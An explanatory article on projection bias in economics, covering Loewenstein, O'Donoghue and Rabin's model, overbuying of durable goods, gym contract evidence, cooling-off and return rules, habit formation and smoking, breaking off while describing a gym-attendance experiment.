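# Projection bias: mispredicting one's own future tastes, and what choices then reveal about preferences

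## What is projection bias?

Projection bias is economists' term for the tendency to expect one's future tastes to resemble one's present tastes more than they will. For example, a person who shops for the week's food while hungry tends to buy more than she will want to eat. She knows she won't be this hungry all week, but she only partly allows for it. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin gave the idea its standard form in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003). They claim that people foresee the direction in which their tastes will change but underestimate the size of the change.

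Real shoppers behave roughly like this. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000), in the first draft of the same paper, describe an experiment in which Gilbert, Gill and Wilson asked some supermarket customers to eat a muffin before they went in. Items that weren't on the customer's shopping list made up 34% of the muffin eaters' purchases and 51% of the others'. The result fits projection bias but doesn't isolate it, because a hungry customer may also buy something to eat on the way home.

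Projection bias is not limited to hunger. People who plan a summer holiday in winter may pick somewhere too warm, and people who have never smoked may underrate the pull of the habit. Loewenstein and colleagues review evidence on illness, ownership, hunger and craving, and find that nearly all of it fits their claim. They concede that noise may be an exception. People seem to expect to get used to it, but in some studies they grow more irritated instead, so they may mispredict the direction of the change as well as its size.

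### States and the formula

Economists model changing tastes with state-dependent utility, u(c, s), which is the satisfaction a person gets from consuming c in state s. The state is whatever determines her tastes at that moment. It can come from outside, like the weather or pressure from friends, or from her own past, as when years of smoking make her crave the next cigarette. "Consuming" also covers owning an object or living with an illness. For a dialysis patient, c is being on dialysis and s is how used to it she is.

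Now let s′ be the state a person is in today and s the state she will be in later. Her prediction of how much she will enjoy c later is

ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − α)u(c, s) + αu(c, s′)

The first term contains her true future taste and the second her present one. The number α (alpha), between 0 and 1, is the strength of the bias. She predicts correctly when α = 0, and when α = 1 she expects to want later exactly what she wants now.

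Suppose the shopper is hungry on Saturday and is considering a box of pastries for Wednesday evening, when she will already have had dinner. The box costs $4 and is worth $10 to her when she is hungry and $2 when she is full. If α is 0.5, she predicts that it will be worth 0.5 × $2 + 0.5 × $10 = $6 on Wednesday, so she buys it. She correctly predicts that she will value the pastries less than she does now, but she predicts only half of the $8 drop. On Wednesday, the box she bought for $4 is worth only $2 to her. Her prediction is 2 + 8α dollars, which exceeds the price only if α is above 0.25, so a bias weaker than that would have done no harm here.

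The same bias can also make her buy too little. If she is full on Saturday and shopping for an evening when she will be hungry, she again predicts that the box will be worth $6 to her, but it will actually be worth $10. At a price of $8 she doesn't buy it, and later regrets it. Projection bias can therefore cause people to buy too much or too little, although for durable goods that a person can buy on any day and cannot easily return, the mistakes add up to overbuying.

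### How a person with the bias chooses

Most decisions involve a string of future days. Write U for a person's true utility over time, which is the sum of u(c, s) over all the days from now on, with later days perhaps discounted. A person with projection bias maximises a different sum:

Ũₜ = Σ δ^τ ũ(c_τ, s_τ | sₜ), for τ from t to T

Here t is today, T is the last day she cares about, and δ is her discount factor, a number no greater than 1. Today's state sₜ appears in every term, so temporary hunger on Saturday affects her forecast for every day of the week.

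Loewenstein and colleagues leave everything else in the standard model unchanged. Their decision-maker knows what state each plan will put her in on each future day. The shopper knows that she will have eaten by Wednesday evening, and misjudges only how fullness will affect her appetite for pastries. (They note that it would make little difference if she instead understood the effect of fullness but underestimated how full she would be.) They also leave it to whoever applies the model to specify how tastes really change, since α yields no predictions without that.

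She may not follow through on her plans, even though she expects to. Suppose that on Saturday she also intends to buy a second box on Wednesday evening, again for $4, because she expects it to be worth $6 to her then. By Wednesday evening she has eaten, so the box is worth only $2 to her and she doesn't buy it. The price is the same and she had dinner as she expected, so she has learned nothing new about the world. Her valuation changed because her state did. Economists call such a reversal dynamic inconsistency.

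Not every misprediction makes a person break her plans. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2002), in a working-paper version, prove that she sticks to them if the difference in utility between any two options is the same in every state. In their example, a student takes up smoking and plans to quit at graduation. Even if she badly underestimates what cigarettes will do to her health, she will still quit on schedule if she predicts her future craving correctly. She breaks her plan only if she underestimates the craving, because the craving changes how much better a cigarette is than no cigarette.

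The model also assumes that she never realizes her forecasts are off. That is a strong assumption, and advice such as "never shop on an empty stomach" suggests that people know about the problem in general. Loewenstein and colleagues mention a "sophisticated" variant, in which a person knows that she overshops when hungry and still does so every time, but they use the simpler version.

### What it is easily confused with

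Present bias means giving extra weight to immediate costs and benefits, and economists often model it as hyperbolic discounting. Like projection bias, it leads to broken plans and regretted purchases, but it can't explain the pastry purchase. The shopper pays the $4 immediately and doesn't enjoy the pastries until Wednesday, so extra weight on the present would make her less keen to buy them. Present bias also wouldn't make her purchases for later days depend on whether she was hungry on Saturday.

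Hyperbolic discounting and projection bias also make plans inconsistent for different reasons. Under hyperbolic discounting, a person's true preferences conflict from one date to the next, and she may know this perfectly well. Under projection bias, her true preferences are consistent, and she revises her plans only because she mispredicted her tastes. In practice, either can lead a household to save less than it planned. But Loewenstein and colleagues point out that when wealth is falling, projection bias leads people to save more than they planned, while hyperbolic discounting still leads them to save too little.

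Projection bias also differs from ordinary uncertainty about the future. Suppose the shopper knows she has an even chance of being hungry on Wednesday, and her hunger on Saturday is unrelated to her hunger on Wednesday. The box is then worth $6 to her on average (half of $10 plus half of $2), and a shopper who was merely uncertain would value it at $6 on any Saturday. With α at 0.5, she values it at $8 if she is hungry while shopping and at $4 if she is full, even though she has the odds right both times. Her valuation reveals the bias because it changes with her hunger on Saturday, which doesn't affect what the box will be worth to her on Wednesday.

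Uncertainty about how a different state will feel could partly explain the mispredictions of first-time drug users, and some economists have modelled addiction as a gamble by people who don't know how vulnerable they are. It is a much weaker explanation for hunger. As Loewenstein and colleagues observed in 2000, nearly everyone passes between hunger and satiety at least once a day and has had every chance to learn the difference.

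Projection bias concerns a person's own future tastes, whereas the "false-consensus effect" is the tendency to overestimate how far other people think, feel and behave as one does oneself. In both errors, the person's judgement falls somewhere between the truth and their own current position, and Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that both may come from anchoring on that position and adjusting too little. The two errors may also be linked. People who own a mug tend to value it more than people who don't (the endowment effect), and in experiments owners overestimate what buyers will pay while buyers underestimate what owners will ask. Follow-up experiments suggested that people misjudge the other side because they misjudge what they themselves would do in its place.

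### Decision utility and experienced utility

The shopper values the pastries at $6 on Saturday and gets $2 of value from them on Wednesday. Both amounts are "utility", but in two senses that economists long failed to distinguish. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) separated them in *Back to Bentham?*. Decision utility is the value of an option as inferred from a person's choices. Experienced utility is the satisfaction she gets from living with what she chose, which is close to what the philosopher Jeremy Bentham meant by "utility" in the eighteenth century.

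In their illustration, a man with profound amnesia owns two toasters. One works normally, and the other gives him a painful shock whenever he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between the toasters. Anyone who inferred his values from his choices would conclude that both are equally good for him.

The shopper's error is in her predicted utility, not her memory. Kahneman and colleagues use "predicted utility" to mean a person's belief about how an outcome will feel. The shopper chooses based on that belief, so her decision utility contains the same error.

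This matters because economists had two standard reasons for ignoring experienced utility. They thought it couldn't be measured, and they thought measuring it was unnecessary because rational people who want good experiences will choose them, so their choices contain all the information needed. Projection bias undercuts the second reason without making the person look irrational. Kahneman (1994), in *New Challenges to the Rationality Assumption*, distinguishes logical criteria of rationality, which concern only whether a person's preferences are consistent with each other, from substantive criteria, which require an independent assessment of how her decisions turn out. On any one Saturday the shopper meets the logical criteria, because she has well-defined preferences and acts on them.

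Kahneman and colleagues do not claim that pleasure and pain are all that matters in life. They apply their concept only where someone has made a separate value judgement that experience is the right standard, and that judgement is easy to make about pastries.

### From "hot" and "cold" states to the model

Loewenstein and colleagues open their paper with Adam Smith, who traced much human misery to "over-rating the difference between one permanent situation and another". The concept of projection bias comes more directly from Loewenstein's own work in the 1990s on what he called hot/cold empathy gaps. People are in a "hot" state when they feel a bodily drive or strong emotion, such as hunger, pain, arousal or craving, and in a "cold" state when they don't. Loewenstein argued that people in cold states underestimate how strongly hot states will influence their own behaviour.

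Some of the experiments on projection bias involved mild drives such as curiosity. Loewenstein, Prelec and Shatto showed people sample geography questions and let them choose between a candy bar and the answers to a further set. Those who chose before attempting the further questions took the candy more often than those who chose afterwards, as if they had not foreseen how curious they would become. In a study by Loewenstein, Nagin and Paternoster, male undergraduates who had just seen arousing photographs put the likelihood that they would behave aggressively on an imagined date at 70%, compared with 50% for the other participants. This result is harder to interpret because, as Loewenstein and colleagues noted, it shows projection bias only if the true likelihood was above 70%, which the experimenters could not observe.

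The joint work with O'Donoghue and Rabin turned these findings into a theory that covers any change of taste, including slow ones such as adaptation to illness or to a higher standard of living. The general definition in the 2000 draft was strict. It required predicted utility and all of its rates of change to lie between their present values and their true future values. By 2002 the authors had moved a version of that definition to an appendix and replaced it with the one-parameter formula.

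They acknowledge the limits of this simplification. The formula uses a single α for every kind of state, so a person who is neither thirsty nor addicted to cocaine must be exactly as bad at imagining thirst as at imagining addiction. It also forces the same error in both directions. In the pastry example, the hungry shopper overstates her later valuation by $4 and the full shopper understates hers by $4, because the error is always α times the $8 gap. A full person may be able to picture hunger quite well while a hungry person cannot picture being full, but the formula cannot represent that difference.

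In an appendix, Loewenstein and colleagues relax the assumption of a single, fixed α in two ways. The first gives each kind of state its own α, which works only if the states contribute separately to utility and do not interact. The second drops the fixed proportion and requires only that predictions lie between present and future tastes, and that they get worse as the present state moves further from the future one. Loewenstein and colleagues call that last condition a natural restriction, but they know of no evidence that directly implies it. The second definition lets hungry and full shoppers err by different amounts, but it no longer sums up the bias in one number. They analyze particular markets and habits with the single α.

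## Why does it lead people to buy too many durable goods?

A durable good is something a person buys once and uses over many days, such as a coat or a tent. Its value to the owner changes from day to day. A tent is worth a lot on a free weekend in July and nothing on a working day in November. A buyer with projection bias relies too heavily on how much she wants the good on the day she is in the shop, so she is too keen to buy on some days and too reluctant on others. Loewenstein and colleagues argue that these errors don't cancel out, because she can come back another day if she wrongly leaves without the good, but she usually can't undo a mistaken purchase.

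### One chance to buy

The good is worth μ (mu) to its owner on a given day, and μ̄ is the long-run average of μ. The good lasts D days and costs P. To keep the algebra short, Loewenstein and colleagues assume that the buyer can't use the good on the day she buys it, that she cares equally about all later days, and that each day's value is independent of every other day's. The last assumption means that whether she wants the good today doesn't help predict whether she will want it tomorrow.

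A buyer who predicts her tastes correctly expects each of the D days to be worth μ̄ on average. The net value of the good to her is

Dμ̄ − P

and today's μ plays no part in it. A buyer with projection bias instead expects each later day to be worth (1 − α)μ̄ + αμ, where μ is today's value. Adding up the D days and subtracting the price gives her perceived net value:

Dμ̄ + αD(μ − μ̄) − P

The middle term is her error. It is positive if she wants the good more than usual today and negative if she wants it less. It grows with D because she makes the same misprediction about every day the good lasts.

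Suppose a coat will last for 100 days. It is worth $1.50 to a buyer on a cold day and $0.50 on a mild one, and the two kinds of day are equally likely. The average daily value μ̄ is then $1, so the coat is worth $100. If α is 0.4, her error is 0.4 × 100 × $0.50 = $20, so she values the coat at $120 if she sees it on a cold day and $80 if she sees it on a mild one.

At $110 she shouldn't buy the coat, but on a single visit she buys it half the time, whenever the day is cold. At $90 she should buy it, but she refuses half the time. Either mistake costs her $10. With only one chance to buy, she is as likely to buy too little as too much.

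### Many chances to buy

Now suppose she passes the shop repeatedly and can buy the coat on any visit, but only once. If she predicts her future tastes correctly, the extra visits make no difference. She buys the coat on the first visit if it is worth the price, and otherwise never buys it.

The buyer with projection bias also believes, on every visit, that the coat is worth buying either now or never. When she sees it for $90 on a mild day, she decides against it for good, with no plan to come back when the weather turns. Then she changes her mind on the next cold day. In effect, she buys on the first day her perceived value reaches the price, so a single cold day is enough to make her buy.

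| Number of visits | Chance that she buys at $110, when she shouldn't | Chance that she never buys at $90, when she should |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 25% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 97% | 3% |

The two chances add up to 100% in every row, so extra visits don't change the total number of mistakes in this example. They lead to more bad purchases and fewer missed bargains.

With unlimited visits she eventually buys at any price up to

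Dμ̄ + αD(μH − μ̄)

where μH is the highest value that μ can take. For the coat this is $120. She buys whenever the price is below $100, as she should, and also when it is between $100 and $120.

The formula depends on her best day, so she overpays most for goods whose value varies widely. Suppose a ski jacket is worth $5.50 on one day in ten and $0.50 on the others. It also averages $1 a day, or $100 over 100 days, but on a good day she would pay up to $280 for it. There is a 41% chance that at least one of five visits falls on a good day. If the jacket were worth exactly $1 every day, she would make no error.

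Many earlier theories explained impulse purchases with hyperbolic discounting. Loewenstein and colleagues think this explains well why someone eats too many potato chips, because small lapses of self-control add up. They find it less convincing for durable goods, because most of the benefit comes after the payment.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Changing some of the assumptions doesn't change the conclusion. *Behavioral Economics*, a set of lecture slides by Bushong (2025), gives an example in which the buyer can wear a winter coat on the day she buys it, so that day is the first of the 100. A buyer who predicts her tastes correctly would pay up to $100.50 on a cold day and $99.50 on a mild one. With projection bias, she would pay up to $120.30 on the cold day and $79.70 on the mild one.

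The chance to come back matters much more. If the shop has only one coat left, or offers the price for one day only, she is back in the single-visit case and errs equally in both directions. Temporary discounts can make things worse for her. Suppose the shop cuts the price to $90 for one mild day, then raises it back to $110. She refuses the coat at $90 and buys it at $110 when the weather turns cold.

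The single-visit result also assumes that the day of the visit is random, but people are more likely to look at coats when they feel cold. If four in five visits fall on cold days, she buys the $110 coat 80% of the time and refuses the $90 coat only 20% of the time, so she overbuys even if she visits only once.

Real weather comes in spells, as do many moods and enthusiasms. Suppose each day has a 90% chance of being like the day before. If she visits on five days in a row, her chance of wrongly buying at $110 falls from 97% to 67%, and her chance of wrongly refusing at $90 rises from 3% to 33%, because she may never see a cold day. If she visits once a week instead, the chances are 93% and 7%. Persistence also gives her a good reason to consider today's weather, since a cold day is likely to be followed by more. But this matters little for a coat that lasts 100 days. Its true value is $102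 on a cold day and $98 on a mild one, while she perceives values of about $121 and $79.

Resale lets her undo the purchase, but it can also increase her loss. Once she owns the coat, it is worth $100 to her, whatever she paid, so she should sell it only for more than that. Suppose she can get $85 for it second-hand. On the first mild day she thinks it is worth about $80 and sells it, which turns a $10 mistake into a loss of about $25. If she then buys another on the next cold day, she can repeat the loss. The model rules this out by allowing only one purchase.

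Finally, buyers may know their own weaknesses. Loewenstein and colleagues suspected in their 2000 draft that people adopt rules such as never buying a car on the first visit to a dealer, but they did not analyze such rules. In the coat example, this rule does little because the shopper still has four chances to buy over five visits, and she ends up with the $110 coat 94% of the time. She does better if she buys only when the coat seems worth the price on two visits in a row. This cuts the figure to 59%, but she then misses the $90 coat 41% of the time.

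She would do better to write down, on each visit, the most she would pay, and then decide by the average. Her figures of $120 and $80 average to the true $100 if she visits on equal numbers of cold and mild days. This works because the formula makes the two errors equal in size, which may not be true of real people. She would also have to distrust the figure that seems right to her at the moment.

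### What a right of return changes

Suppose the shop lets her return the coat for a full refund. She still visits five times, but after buying the coat she decides once, on a random later day, whether to keep it. At $110 she buys it 97% of the time and keeps it only if the day she decides is cold, so she ends up with it 48% of the time, and the right to return it halves the number of bad purchases.

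But she applies the same test to the $90 coat. On a mild day she thinks it is worth only $80, so she sends back a coat she should have kept. She ends up without it 52% of the time, compared with 3% when she couldn't return it. The right to return coats has removed the bias towards buying, but she still makes as many mistakes as before.

Her mistakes accumulate toward whichever decision she can't undo, and that can also be the decision not to own the coat. If she reconsiders every day for two weeks, and one mild day is enough to make her return it, she almost certainly returns it at either price. She then buys too little, unless she buys the coat again.

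Most buyers are probably slower to return things, because of the endowment effect. If owning the coat adds $35 to the least she would accept to give it up, she now wants $115 for it on a mild day. She therefore keeps it whether it was a good purchase at $90 or a bad one at $110.

Loewenstein and colleagues add that buyers don't foresee this attachment, so they make purchases with "a false sense of their reversibility". They conclude that this error makes money-back guarantees cheaper for shops to offer. They also suggest that projection bias strengthens the endowment effect, because an owner who thinks about parting with an object underestimates how quickly she would get used to being without it.

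A generous return policy may therefore increase sales without producing many returns. Data on how many goods people send back, and after what sort of weather, are one of the main sources of evidence on whether projection bias exists outside the laboratory.

### What sellers gain

The middle term of the perceived value, αD(μ − μ̄), also measures how much a seller can gain by exciting a customer. If a salesman raises her value of the coat by $1 for that day only, the price she is willing to pay rises by αD dollars, or $40. A customer who predicted correctly wouldn't pay any more, because the excitement will be gone before she wears the coat. Loewenstein and colleagues explain several sales tactics this way, including enticing displays and mood music. Sellers also have reason to press for an immediate decision, or to offer one-click buying, so that customers buy before their excitement fades.

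In the 2000 draft, Loewenstein and colleagues formally model such a seller as a dealer without competitors who chooses both a price and an amount of "sales hype". Hype costs the dealer money and produces real excitement in the buyer, which then fades. Suppose the excitement is worth $1 on the first day and halves every day after that, and the product has a 99% chance of surviving each further day. The excitement is worth about $2 over the product's life, but with α at 0.4, the buyer expects it to be worth about $41.

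They prove that a dealer who knows about the bias uses more hype and charges a higher price than if customers predicted correctly, and that more people buy the product when they shouldn't. Bad purchases are more common when the excitement fades faster or the product lasts longer. The dealer also strictly prefers a binding contract, and customers don't object to one because they don't expect to want to change their minds. But the excitement gives real pleasure while it lasts, so buyers as a group can end up better off despite the extra bad purchases if the dealer responds to the bias with a large enough increase in hype.

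Sellers can also turn a good that isn't durable into one that is. If a firm rented out the coat by the day, a customer would pay at most $1.50 on cold days and $0.50 on mild days, or $100 over 100 days with equal numbers of each. She would make no mistakes, because she would have nothing to predict. By selling her the coat outright on a cold day, the firm can collect $120. Loewenstein and colleagues call this "intertemporal bundling" and give season ski passes, vacation time shares and health-club memberships as examples. A health club that sells memberships instead of single visits profits from a new customer's belief that her enthusiasm will last.

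### The evidence from gyms

Gym contracts are useful evidence here because the records show both what people paid for and how often they came. DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006), in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, followed 7,752 members of three New England health clubs over about three years. At the two larger clubs, customers without a discount could pay about $85 a month, ten times that for a year, or $100 for a ten-visit pass. The monthly contract renewed automatically until the member cancelled it, while the annual one expired at the end of the year.

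Members who paid more than $70 a month came 4.3 times a month on average, so each visit cost them over $17, compared with $10 with the pass. Four in five monthly members would have saved money by paying per visit. Over the whole membership, unsubsidized members paid the club about $1,400 on average, about $600 more than they would have paid per visit.

Members mispredicted their attendance. They expected to come 9.5 times a month and actually came 4.17 times. At 9.5 visits, an $80 monthly fee would be about $8.40 a visit and a better deal than the pass. Some people may also prefer a flat fee even if it costs more, because they dislike paying at the door or want each visit to be free so that they have no excuse to stay at home.

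In 2003, Loewenstein and colleagues offered projection bias as one explanation for an early version of these results: people join when they are enthusiastic about exercise and expect to stay that way. DellaVigna and Malmendier prefer the explanation that members are overconfident about their future self-control, or about how efficiently they will manage tiresome tasks. On the self-control account, a member knows how she will feel about exercise next month but wrongly believes that she will make herself go anyway. DellaVigna and Malmendier add that persuasion by the clubs' sales staff could also explain most of the findings, though in their comparison it doesn't account for the members' inflated forecasts.

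The cancellations favour overconfidence over projection bias as the explanation. On average, 2.31 full months passed between a member's last visit and the end of the membership, which at $80 a month would cost about $185. Members on the monthly contract were also 17% more likely than those on the annual contract to stay enrolled beyond a year, although they paid extra for the freedom to leave at any time. Overconfident people delay cancelling because they keep expecting to do it soon. Projection bias predicts prompt cancellation, because a member who has lost interest in exercise should expect to stay uninterested. Loewenstein and colleagues concede that their theory is unlikely to explain the delays.

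Projection bias could still have contributed to the decision to join. Testing this would require knowing whether people who joined on a day when they were unusually enthusiastic made worse forecasts than people who joined on an ordinary day, but billing and attendance records don't measure enthusiasm. The gym study is strong evidence that people buy too many visits in advance, but it only weakly supports projection bias as the reason.

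### Cooling-off periods and return rights

Some American states impose cooling-off periods on door-to-door sales, and many make couples wait after filing before they can marry or divorce. A delay helps if the buyer is likely to feel differently by the end of it. In the coat example, suppose the shop makes her come back another day to confirm. Each of her five visits now leads to a purchase only if the day of the visit and the day she confirms are both cold. The chance that she wrongly buys the coat at $110 falls from 97% to 76%, but the chance that she wrongly passes it up at $90 rises from 3% to 24%.

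A delay works better against hype than against the weather, because cold weather can come back but the excitement from a sales pitch fades and doesn't return. When Loewenstein and colleagues add a cooling-off period to their model of the dealer, fewer people make purchases they shouldn't, even if the dealer changes nothing. The dealer also lowers the price and cuts back on hype, since much of it will have worn off by the time the customer confirms. But everyone loses the use of the product during the delay, which is the only drawback for someone without the bias. Loewenstein and colleagues don't claim that the benefits always outweigh this loss. The case for a cooling-off period is strongest when excitement fades quickly and the first days of ownership aren't worth much.

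Michel and Stenzel (2021), in *Model-based evaluation of cooling-off policies*, find that once the firm adjusts its price, neither a waiting period nor a right of return always helps consumers, and neither is always better than the other, even though a right of return spares customers the wait. The reasoning is clearest in their 2019 working paper of the same title, in which a single firm sells a product that each customer uses once, some time after buying it. At any moment some customers are keen on it and the rest are not, and their mood may change before they use it. The firm can charge a high price that only keen customers will pay, or a low price that everyone will pay.

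Suppose the product is worth $150 to a customer who is keen when she uses it and $50 to one who isn't. Half of the customers are keen at any time, and α is 0.5. On average the product is worth $100, but keen customers expect $125 and the others expect $75. If the product costs the firm $55 to make, and if waiting and returning are free, the formulas in the working paper give these outcomes:

| Policy | Price | Who ends up with the product | Their average gain |
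|---|---|---|---|
| None | $125 | The half who are keen when they buy | −$25 |
| Cooling-off period | $75 | Everyone | +$25 |
| Right of return | $150 | The quarter who are keen both when they buy and when they use it | $0 |

Without any policy, the firm makes more money by selling to the keen half of customers at $125 than to everyone at $75. With a cooling-off period, only a quarter of customers would be keen on both dates and confirm at $125, so the firm does better by cutting the price to $75. With a right of return, nobody keeps a product that is worth less to her than the price. But because only keen customers then keep it, the firm charges the full $150.

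The ranking depends on the numbers. If the product costs $80 to make, the firm keeps the price at $125 even with a cooling-off period, and customers who confirm their purchase lose $25 on average. A right of return would leave them no worse off. Michel and Stenzel also show that firms don't always offer returns voluntarily when customers would benefit.

In the model, the right of return works so well partly because customers use the product only once. By the time they decide whether to send it back, they know exactly what it is worth to them. But when the owner of a coat decides whether to return it, she still has to predict about 100 days of wear, and that day's weather affects her prediction just as it did in the shop. The model therefore probably overstates the value of return rights for durable goods.

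The European Union has chosen a right of return and recently made it easier to use. According to ECC-Net's *New law makes it easier to cancel online purchases* (2026), consumers generally have 14 calendar days to withdraw from a purchase made at a distance without penalty. If the seller doesn't tell them about this right, the period can grow by up to a year and two weeks. De Smedt explains in *New EU rules on withdrawing from online contracts* that since 19 June 2026, businesses that sell to consumers through a website or app must also provide a prominent withdrawal function, or "withdrawal button". The button is meant to make leaving an online contract as simple as entering one, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Withdrawal button as compliance risk for EU and non-EU businesses* (2026).

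The button makes the coat easier to return, but it doesn't weaken the buyer's attachment to it once it has arrived. Two weeks may also be too short for her tastes to change. If each day has a 90% chance of being like the day before, a buyer who orders a coat on a cold day has a 23% chance of seeing no mild day in the next 14. As ECC-Net points out, the duty to provide the button doesn't cover sales by telephone or at the door, where a salesperson can influence the customer's mood directly.

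## What happens when tastes change steadily instead of fluctuating?

The coat's value rose and fell around an average of $1 a day, so the buyer sometimes overvalued it and sometimes undervalued it. Other tastes mostly move in one direction. The thrill of a new gadget wears off, coffee grows on people, and a higher income soon feels normal. A person with projection bias then makes the same kind of mistake every time she considers a purchase, buying too much if her taste will fade and too little if it will grow.

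### Novelty and acquired tastes

Suppose a games console is worth $1 to its buyer on the first day, loses 1% of its value each day after that, and lasts 100 days. Its true value to her is about $63, but it would be worth $100 if the novelty never wore off. With α at 0.4, she gives 60% of the weight to $63 and 40% to $100, so she is willing to pay about $78.

Loewenstein and colleagues derive this case in their 2002 working paper. The buyer of the console overvalues it even if she visits the shop only once, whereas the buyer of the coat had to visit several times before her errors led her to overbuy. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that people also plan overly long holidays because they expect the ninth day on the beach to be nearly as enjoyable as the first. Similarly, someone may buy a small house in a rich neighbourhood partly because it would impress the people in her current apartment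 building. She underestimates how soon she will compare it with her new neighbours' larger houses.

Suppose an espresso machine is worth $0.50 a day to its owner for the first 50 days, while she is learning to like espresso, and $1.50 a day for the next 50. It is worth $100 in total, but with α at 0.4 she values it at only $80 in the shop, so she turns it down at $90. A cold day would eventually have persuaded her to buy the coat, but coming back another day doesn't help here, because her taste for espresso won't grow until she has the machine. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that firms may offer free trials to overcome this kind of underbuying. A trial would have to last long enough for the taste to develop, or at least for the customer to become attached to the product.

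These are predictions from the model, which Loewenstein and colleagues do not test on purchase records.

### Getting used to a standard of living

A person can also get used to a level of spending. Economists speak of habit formation when consuming more today makes a person want more later. In the model that Loewenstein and colleagues use, s is the level of consumption she is used to, and it moves towards what she actually consumes:

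sₜ = (1 − γ)sₜ₋₁ + γcₜ₋₁

The number γ (gamma), which is above 0 and at most 1, determines how quickly she gets used to a new level of consumption. Her satisfaction, v(c − s), depends on how far her consumption c exceeds her habit s, and each further dollar adds less than the one before.

A higher habit therefore lowers the satisfaction she gets from any given amount and makes an extra dollar more valuable. Someone who is used to eating in restaurants enjoys each meal less, but would also find it harder to go without. A person with projection bias underestimates both effects.

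Suppose she has $30 to spend over two periods, with no interest and no preference for earlier satisfaction. Her satisfaction in each period is ln(c − s), her starting habit is 0, and her habit in the second period equals what she spent in the first. If she spends c in the first period, she has 30 − c left, which is 30 − 2c more than she is used to. Each dollar she spends early therefore costs her twice, because it leaves her a dollar less to spend and raises her habit by a dollar. If she predicts her tastes correctly, she maximises

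ln(c) + ln(30 − 2c)

and spends $7.50 in the first period and $22.50 in the second. With projection bias, she maximises

ln(c) + (1 − α)ln(30 − 2c) + α ln(30 − c)

The last term is how the second period would feel if her habit were still 0. With α at 0.5, she spends about $9.14 in the first period. The mistake does her little harm here, since she ends up as well off as someone who predicted correctly but had only $29.27 to spend instead of $30. With α at 1, she would spend $15 in each period, and in the second she would have nothing beyond what she was used to.

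Loewenstein and colleagues prove that a person with projection bias plans to spend too much early and too little late, over any number of periods. The proof assumes that someone who predicted correctly would start by spending at least as much as she was used to. A starting habit of 0 guarantees this. If the starting habit is very high, it may be best to cut back at first to break it, and the bias can then raise or lower spending.

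With only two periods, she has no plan to revise, because she simply spends whatever is left in the second. If she spreads the same $30 over three periods, with α again at 0.5, she changes her mind after the first:

| | First period | Second period | Third period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending with correct prediction | $3.33 | $8.33 | $18.33 |
| Her plan in the first period | $4.67 | $9.06 | $16.27 |
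| What she actually spends | $4.67 | $9.54 | $15.78 |

By the second period she is used to spending $4.67, so extra spending in either remaining period seems more valuable than she expected. The difference is larger for the second period, because she planned to spend less in it than in the third. She therefore spends $0.48 more than planned in the second period and leaves less for the third.

Loewenstein and colleagues prove this upward revision for three periods, provided she spends more than her starting habit in the first. They also assume that the value of an extra dollar falls more and more slowly as her spending rises above her habit (v‴ > 0). This is true of the logarithm, and of any v under which people don't become more averse to a given gamble as they get richer. If v‴ were 0, she would keep to her plan, and if it were negative, she would revise her spending down. They expect the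 result to hold over more periods but have not proved it.

Money also comes to seem more valuable. In the example, an extra dollar of total income seems worth about 25% more to her in the second period than in the first. Its value would have stayed the same if she had predicted correctly. The proof again covers three periods in which she is building up a habit, but it doesn't need the condition on v‴.

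This could lead people to work more than they intended. In their 2002 working paper, Loewenstein and colleagues describe a person with α at 1 who will live for 60 years and earns $1,000 for each year she works. At first she plans to work for 27 years and spend $450 a year. A year later, having got used to $450, she plans to work for 29 years and spend $484 a year. The year after that, she plans to work for 30 years and spend $501 a year, and she ends up working all 60 years.

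The example is extreme, and Loewenstein and colleagues are wary of drawing conclusions about work from it, because people may get used to leisure too. They also cite evidence that people predict their retirement dates fairly well, although that may be because many retire at customary ages.

The strength of these habits is hard to judge from spending records. Dynan looked for habit formation in household spending on food and found none. Loewenstein and colleagues cite this work and reply that people may form habits without planning for them. A person with α at 1 would plan her spending as if she had no habits. But so would a person who really had none, so Dynan's finding doesn't favour projection bias over the simpler explanation that people don't form these habits.

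### Smoking and other addictions

Most economic models treat addiction as a strong form of habit formation. Loewenstein and colleagues think underestimating the craving may matter more than underestimating the harm for someone like the student who meant to quit at graduation.

According to a 1994 report by the US Department of Health and Human Services, only 15% of high school students who smoked less than one cigarette a day predicted that they might be smoking in five years, but 42% were, and 28% were smoking daily. Among students who smoked more than a pack a day, 68% predicted that they would still be smoking, and 80% were still smoking at least half a pack a day.

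Occasional smokers appear to make the larger error, as one would expect if they cannot imagine a craving they have never had. But heavy smokers, who know the craving well, also underestimated how many of them would go on smoking. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that they may have answered soon after a cigarette, when their craving was low, or may have been too optimistic about their self-control. If so, the occasional smokers may have been too optimistic as well, in which case projection bias would explain only part of the occasional smokers' error.

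Later studies in other countries also found that many occasional smokers continue. SIRUS, a Norwegian research institute, followed nearly 1,000 people from adolescence to young adulthood. Of those who smoked occasionally at 21, 17% smoked daily at 27, 26% still smoked occasionally, and 57% had quit. These figures don't measure what the smokers had expected. In a New Zealand study reported by Medical Xpress (2015), occasional smokers aged 21 tended to think that quitting would be easy, but many still smoked at 38, and around 13% smoked daily. Since some of the New Zealanders and most of the Norwegians did quit, expecting to stop was a reasonable forecast for many individuals. The American data are better evidence of bias because they compare the share of a group who expected to smoke with the share who did.

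Cravings also rise and fall from hour to hour. Giordano and colleagues asked heroin addicts at a clinic to choose whether to receive extra money or an extra dose of buprenorphine, a substitute drug, at a visit five days later. Those who chose just before receiving that day's dose valued the extra one almost twice as much as those who chose just after. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that such swings discourage people from quitting when their craving is strong and, when it is weak, lead them to start painful attempts that fail.

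### The gym experiment

Exercise may be an acquired taste. If so, projection bias would make people exercise too little at first, because they wouldn't foresee how much they would come to like it. Acland and Levy (2014), in *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance*, tried to create this taste and test whether people predicted it. They recruited 120 University of California, Berkeley students and staff who did not go to a gym regularly, and kept 111 in the final sample.

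Acland and Levy paid every participant $25 to visit the campus gym once in the first week, so that all of them learned how to use it. Over the next four weeks, the 54 people in the treatment group could earn $100 by going twice a week, and 43 of them did. The 57 people in the control group did not get this offer. Before and after those four weeks, both groups predicted how often they would go in five later weeks.

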